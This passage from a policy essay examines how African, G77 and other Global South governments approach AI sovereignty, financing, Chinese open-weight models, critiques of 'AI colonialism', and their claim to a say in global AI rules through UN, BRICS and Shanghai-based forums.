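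The African Union asks development partners to support member states in building "their datasets, compute capabilities, skills" and research, and asks companies to invest. This is in tension with sovereignty, since a donor who pays for a data centre will have preferences about whose chips it uses. Still, the African Union seems to have judged that having no data centre is worse.

The strategy lacks funding. Under its call for action, the African Union Commission is to find "innovative financing mechanisms" and member states are to mobilise domestic resources, but it gives no sum for either. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali issued the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and announced a fund with a target of $60 billion, to be raised from public, private and philanthropic sources. If fully raised, the fund would be far larger than the Indian and Brazilian programmes,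 though it would have to serve more than 50 countries.

### The G77: finance, training and technology transfer

The G77 speaks through the member that holds its chair, which is Uruguay in 2026. Its joint positions are broad because they have to suit members as different as Singapore and Chad. At their Havana summit in September 2023, the group's leaders rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries and asked for technology transfer, finance and help with training.

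The General Assembly took up much of this in resolution 78/311 of July 2024, on international cooperation in building AI capacity. China proposed it, more than 140 states co-sponsored it and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution encourages governments to share knowledge, train people, give technical assistance and do joint research. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which seems to be a criticism of American export controls. However, it calls for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", the standard UN formula, which leaves companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI free to refuse.

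Governments repeat these requests in national speeches. Digital Watch, which summarises General Assembly debates, lists faster technology transfer, investment in infrastructure, digital literacy and talent, and a say for smaller states in the rules. Many of the bloc's poorer members need electricity more urgently than chips. Roughly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home, so a subscription to even the best model is no use to them. Governments in that position can sincerely support a resolution against technology monopolies and still spend borrowed money on power lines first.

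The four positions are therefore less compatible than their shared vocabulary implies. Brazil wants UN rules, but India would lose something if those rules annoyed the American companies it is trying to attract. The African Union needs donors and investors, many of them from the countries that Lula criticises. China can join the G77 in asking for technology transfer and still decide which of its own technology to share. All of them could agree on cheaper compute and more training, which are also the demands that would require the United States and China to give up the least.

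### Can they afford it, and do they need it?

David Grigorian doubts that most developing countries should attempt an industrial policy for AI. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, 2026), he argues that public debt is already high, that AI industrial policies are costly, and that governments often measure their full cost to the budget poorly. He would have these countries adopt AI instead, by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use the technology.

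The sums support him, at least at the frontier. The biggest US technology companies were expected to spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026, or $1.8 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of India's five-year budget in under a day, Brazil's in a little over two days and the whole Kigali fund in about a month. India and Brazil are also among the richest and most capable states in the group. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* says that the upgrades needed to run AI steadily often demand more capital and technical capacity than governments can mobilise quickly. It recommends that the World Bank and the IMF treat AI infrastructure as a core part of what they finance. That would spread the cost, but in most cases it would add to the debt that worries Grigorian.

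Governments that adopt foreign-managed models also have to pay every month to run them. *Artificial Intelligence as Economic Infrastructure*, published in the Cornell Policy Review, argues that these payments limit the growth of any capability at home, and that governments accept the terms because budgets are tight and voters want results. This is a serious problem for the advice to adopt first. A ministry that builds its tax system around an American model saves money now but has more to lose from the next order like the one in June 2026. The article suggests partial remedies that a poor state could afford, such as procurement rules, control over data, open-source development and compute shared with neighbouring countries.

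A UN panel of scientists has given the adopters some support. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises a brief that the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence issued in November 2026. Countries can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own, and the panel thinks they should choose based on the problem they want to solve. It considers the effect of frontier models on national productivity still uncertain. Narrower systems and adapted open-weight models can meet local needs at modest cost, using rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The panel considers data the layer that countries can reuse most and the one that attracts the least investment.

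The panel describes this as "enabling sovereign AI". That is sovereignty in something like Belli's sense but not in the strict one, since the owner of the rented compute can stop renting it out. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, and the message suits a country whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models. The panel's reasoning is still sound for many uses, such as advising farmers in Hausa, because a model that does this does not get worse when a laboratory in San Francisco releases a better one.

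The reasoning is much weaker where AI is used against somebody. A bank's defences have to be good enough for the attackers it faces, and last year's excellent model is little help if the attackers have a newer one. Banks in the Global South had no guarantee of access to Mythos 5 for their own defence. Competing companies face a similar problem, since an outsourcing firm in Bengaluru loses contracts if its rivals have a clearly better model. The panel reportedly concludes that its approach lets countries "sidestep many AI risks". It may avoid the risks that come from their own use of AI, but it does not protect them from a cyberattack launched from abroad with someone else's model.

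The evidence so far is mixed on how much a lag matters. Anthropic's tests after the June order suggest that weaker models were good enough, but the tests cover only one case, and Anthropic had an interest in the result.

### Chinese open-weight models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. At least on ordinary benchmarks, a country that can run Kimi is far less than three years behind, the lag that Amodei's case for withholding chips relies on.

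Many governments could run such a model. Kimi K2, an earlier version from 2025, has a trillion parameters, which take up a terabyte of memory at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least 13 chips, or in practice two servers with eight each. Those servers cost roughly half a million dollars at 2025 prices, thousands of times less than India's programme. One copy would serve a ministry, but a national service would need thousands of chips. Neither the American nor the Chinese government could delete a copy held on another government's servers.

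Open weights end one kind of dependence, because a state that has the weights, the chips and a few good engineers cannot lose its existing capability to an order like the one in June. The engineers matter as much as the weights. CSIS's *An Open Door* says developing countries recognise that they risk a new cycle of "digital colonialism" if they cannot adapt existing models or build new ones. The African Union's emphasis on skills therefore looks shrewder than a plan that begins with buying GPUs.

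A government that adopts a Chinese open-source model remains dependent in other ways, partly on China. Most of the chips still come from American designers, and using the obvious alternative, Huawei's Ascend, risks US penalties. The model's Chinese developers chose its training data and decided how it should treat sensitive subjects. A government that downloads the model can retrain some of that behaviour but has no reliable way to find all of it. CSIS also lists security risks among the drawbacks of open-source AI, since attackers can download the same files.

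Access to the next version is the larger problem. Chinese companies publish weights because it currently suits them and their government, and Pordeus León describes open-source systems as part of Beijing's bid to shape how the world governs AI. That policy could change as quickly as American policy did between January and May 2025. If Kimi's developer stopped publishing, a government in Nairobi or Brasília could keep using K3.1 Pro indefinitely, but its three-month lag would grow by a month every month.

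## AI colonialism and the claim to a say in the rules

A government in Nairobi that rents American chips or downloads a Chinese model is using technology designed by people elsewhere, who can withhold the next version. Some writers call this relationship colonial. Many governments argue more narrowly that people whose lives AI will change should have a say in its rules, a demand they can make without calling the relationship colonial.

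### The colonial thesis

Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, compared Western technology companies with colonial powers, arguing that both want to control the infrastructure through which a society communicates and present that control as help. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images, and justified the project partly as humanitarian aid. Birhane objected that the company had appointed itself the authority on where Africans live. She also noted differences from traditional colonialism, since companies drive algorithmic colonization more than states do and use no brute force. Birhane rejects the companies' business model but not AI itself, and praises a Kenyan team's model for spotting disease in cassava plants.

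Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, borrowed the term "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlive formal empire, and looked for those patterns in who labels training data, whom companies test their systems on and who writes the rules. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. They drew on Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who argue that companies now appropriate human life by recording it as data, much as empires took land, and that this happens to people in rich countries too. *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI by the American journalist Karen Hao, compares the leading AI companies to empires that claim resources they do not own, rely on cheap labour and justify themselves by pointing to a worse rival.

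Between them, these writers make three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

Critics argue that AI companies take data and labour from poorer countries. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Nairobi had read descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse to help OpenAI build a safety filter. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour, which also covered Sama's other costs. Mohamed and colleagues accept that such work can bring income and flexibility, but object to the very low pay and poor protection.

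Critics also argue that poorer countries depend on foreign infrastructure. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs, points out that the "AI factory" of Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, runs on Nvidia hardware and that Nvidia is a shareholder in Cassava. This is better evidence than Birhane's figure that Nigeria imports 90% of its software, which she took from an undated advocacy web page. The US order of June 2026 showed the risks of this dependence.

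Finally, critics argue that other countries make the rules for the Global South. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows, because they felt it did not reflect their concerns. The case also counts against the colonial comparison, since all three were G20 members and free to refuse.

### Is "colonial" the right word?

Most use of AI is voluntary. Nobody forces an engineer in Lagos to use Claude, and the rapid growth in Nigerian users suggests that they find these tools useful. Critics can reply that the people who buy an AI system may use it on others who have not consented. Birhane describes lenders that judge borrowers by their browsing history and location, and camera networks in Johannesburg that tend to flag Black manual workers as "unusual". Two of the best-known lending apps in Kenya were run from California.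 The reply works for lending and surveillance but is much weaker for chatbots, where the user is usually the person affected. The company behind the Johannesburg cameras is also South African, so local ownership did not prevent the problem there.

The absence of conquest is a more serious problem for the colonial comparison. Colonial powers killed, enslaved and governed people who had no lawful way to make them leave. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonialism's function was to seize resources for profit, and that this can continue without the violence. But governments now have powers that no colony had. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, and the companies had to comply. "Dependence" describes most of the evidence at least as well. Unlike "dependence", "colonial" also implies that some countries are short of money and computing power today partly because of empire.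 Mohamed and colleagues cite economic research for that link, which could hold even if no AI company behaved like a coloniser.

Governments that restrict their own citizens can use this language too. China wrote in a July 2026 position paper for the UN that countries "should respect each other's digital sovereignty" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). A government can use that principle to resist an American company's terms, or to dismiss foreign criticism of its censorship. Birhane's work offers such governments little support. She warned that Kenya's biometric identity scheme could leave minorities stateless, because officials had long made it hard for them to get the documents needed to enrol.

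Chinese suppliers fit the description as well. Birhane writes mostly about Western companies and lists Harare among the cities introducing facial recognition, but mentions only in a footnote that the technology came from China. If an American system in Harare would be an example of algorithmic colonisation, so is this one. Other critics apply the standard more evenly. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two civil society coalitions, blame "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). Mohamed and colleagues had already warned against reducing the world to "West and the rest". Applying the thesis to Chinese companies too makes it more consistent, but it then no longer supports the idea that switching to Chinese suppliers is a liberation. Khalid (2026) makes roughly that case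 in *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO*, calling the spread of Chinese open models "the strategic provision of the building blocks for digital sovereignty".

### Who takes part in making the rules

The best-known figure on participation comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The report examined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of them. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven.

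| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

The result depends on which initiatives were counted. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7 countries could have joined them all. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which involved nearly every country. The figure therefore measures exclusion from groups with limited membership rather than from every discussion of AI. Those groups still matter because they include most of the countries with leading developers. The regional gap is also too wide for a different sample to remove easily.

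Countries that help negotiate an AI agreement may still not sign it. Okolo and Raji note that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, but that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. By contrast, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration issued in Kigali. Okolo and Raji want poorer countries to help start agreements instead of being asked to sign finished ones, and they propose rotating leadership and regional working groups with real decision-making power.

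Some of the obstacles are domestic. South Africa has campaigned for developing countries to help write the rules, but its communications minister withdrew the country's draft AI policy in April 2026. At least six of the draft's 67 academic references were fabricated, and SAIIA reports that the department had used generative AI to write it without checking the output. Poorer governments also have far fewer specialists. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

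### The argument against coalition control

The claim to a say leads to an argument against leaving advanced AI to a US-led coalition:

1. Advanced AI will seriously affect people in every country.
2. People whom a power seriously affects should have a say in how its holders use it.
3. Coalition control gives people outside the coalition no say.
4. The coalition's control would therefore lack legitimacy.

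In 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence wrote that equity requires "more voices" in decisions about technology that affects everyone, and doubted that any group of states "could (or should)" control AI. A UN press release, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, warned that the effects of AI could be imposed on most people "without their having any say".

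Supporters of a coalition agree that AI will affect everyone, but they conclude that few governments should control it. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, each additional government that holds its weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. That is a good reason to limit who holds the most dangerous systems, but a much weaker reason to limit who helps set the rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, but nearly every country has joined it, and members without the weapons take part in its review conferences. They also secured a promise of negotiations on disarmament. The five still have their weapons more than fifty years later, so a say in the rules does not ensure that powerful states keep their promises.

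**Is being affected enough?** Robert Nozick gave the classic counterexample in 1974 to the principle that people should have a say in whatever affects them. If four men propose to a woman, her choice seriously affects all of them, but none of them gets a vote. The principle is far too broad in that form, but its defenders can narrow it to power that people cannot reasonably escape, especially the power of governments. The June 2026 order meets that test because it excluded people by nationality, while Anthropic's choice of which features to build next does not. The narrower principle supports a say over access restrictions, safety standards and dangerous deployments, but not over every product decision a Californian company makes.

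**Could the coalition share the benefits without sharing votes?** A farmer with malaria may care far more about a new drug than about a seat on a committee. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, treat sharing benefits and sharing decisions as separate requirements. They ask who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in standards and who gains the capacity to build, and they base these tests on a duty of international cooperation under the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has signed that covenant but never ratified it, so the legal argument is weakest against the country that matters most. The practical argument is better, because people without a say have little recourse when a donor stops giving or gives the wrong thing, and developers may not learn what is going wrong. AI models still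 perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

**Do states speak for their people?** Giving the government of Belarus a vote does not give Belarusians a say, which is a serious objection to treating UN votes as the voice of humanity. But it does not favour the coalition, since Washington does not represent Belarusians either, and some of the governments that might stay outside, such as Brazil's, are elected. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance offered one answer to the question of who should speak when they took their own demands to the UN, including public investment in compute. Nobody elected them, but they can criticise southern governments in a way that those governments' diplomats will not.

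The claim in step 3 that the coalition leaves outsiders without a say is too strong, since other democracies could join. It is close to the truth for a country that cannot meet the entry conditions or that joins with little to contribute.

Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls attempts to consolidate AI governance "premature" and favours many decentralised efforts that can adapt quickly. The UN's record supports the argument about speed. Its advisory body published its blueprint in September 2024, and the first UN dialogue on AI governance met 22 months later, in July 2026. The United States and China can also each veto a Security Council resolution. But the decentralised efforts Brookings favours include the clubs that left out 118 countries.

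Slowness is a good reason not to let a UN committee decide when a company may release a model, but it doesn't justify refusing foreigners advance notice, published rules or a way to appeal. The coalition could promise all of these without a UN vote, and doing so would strengthen its claim to legitimacy. The argument's unqualified conclusion is therefore too strong, because legitimacy comes in degrees.

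### What governments have done with the claim

In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a joint statement on AI governance. They wanted the UN at the core of that governance and complained of a "legitimacy gap" in how the world governs digital technology. They also warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could "create new forms of technological dependence" if only a few actors controlled it. China, which signed the statement, is home to several of the actors most likely to do so. The leaders' guidelines cover only civilian uses, so they don't address military power, the main subject of Amodei's argument for a coalition.

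The General Assembly went further in August 2025, when its resolution 79/325 set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* records. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, the month the dialogue first met. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That is a real gain in participation, but the dialogue is only a forum for discussion and the panel is only advisory.

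Ministers from the Global South raised the complaint at the UN Security Council in September 2026. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She objected to these countries being given standards they had not properly helped to write. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei also attended the session and urged governments to cooperate.

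The US government rejects UN oversight of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later Trump dismissed concern about AI risks as a "hoax". The US still takes part in some discussions, and it planned to send a senior diplomat to the UN's Bridgetown summit that November. But it objects to giving the UN authority, which the southern ministers' demand would eventually require if they wanted binding rules.

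The Bridgetown summit avoided that confrontation. Barbados and the UN hosted it on 23 November 2026, with no negotiated outcome planned. Guterres called on states to develop, within a year, a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight of advanced models. His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, had described the proposal beforehand as neither a treaty nor regulation. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of GPUs, provided jointly by governments, companies and philanthropies, to give every country a basic amount of computing power. A pool shared by several Caribbean states makes more sense than a national supercomputer in each, but the plan relies on donors, and somebody would still have to buy the chips from Nvidia or a competitor.

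Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and said this should be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. A kill switch would let Barbados shut off a model it no longer trusted, but wouldn't prevent it from losing one it wanted to keep, as users did in June 2026. Liability would probably be harder to win, because a country of fewer than 300,000 people has little leverage over a company that can stop selling there.

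China has offered governments another forum. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed a year earlier. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also names Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and describes the organisation as outside the UN system. Only a year before, the BRICS leaders had written that the world must avoid fragmented AI governance "at all costs". Guterres nevertheless attended the signing. By August the organisation had 38 members.

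The United States and India did not join the organisation. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India could lose influence over rules that other BRICS members are helping to write. India's absence also weakens any claim that the organisation represents the Global South.

Xi Jinping said at the accompanying conference that no single country should monopolise AI, and he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Khalid lists other offers, including help for 30 more countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system. None of these offers gives the recipients a vote. A Brazilian who objects to the American coalition because it offers chips without real power over the leading models should judge Shanghai by the same standard.

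Joining the Shanghai organisation may also put countries at odds with Washington. Stanciuc reports that in August Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Indonesia had already joined, and analysts quoted in *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) warned that membership could limit its access to American models.
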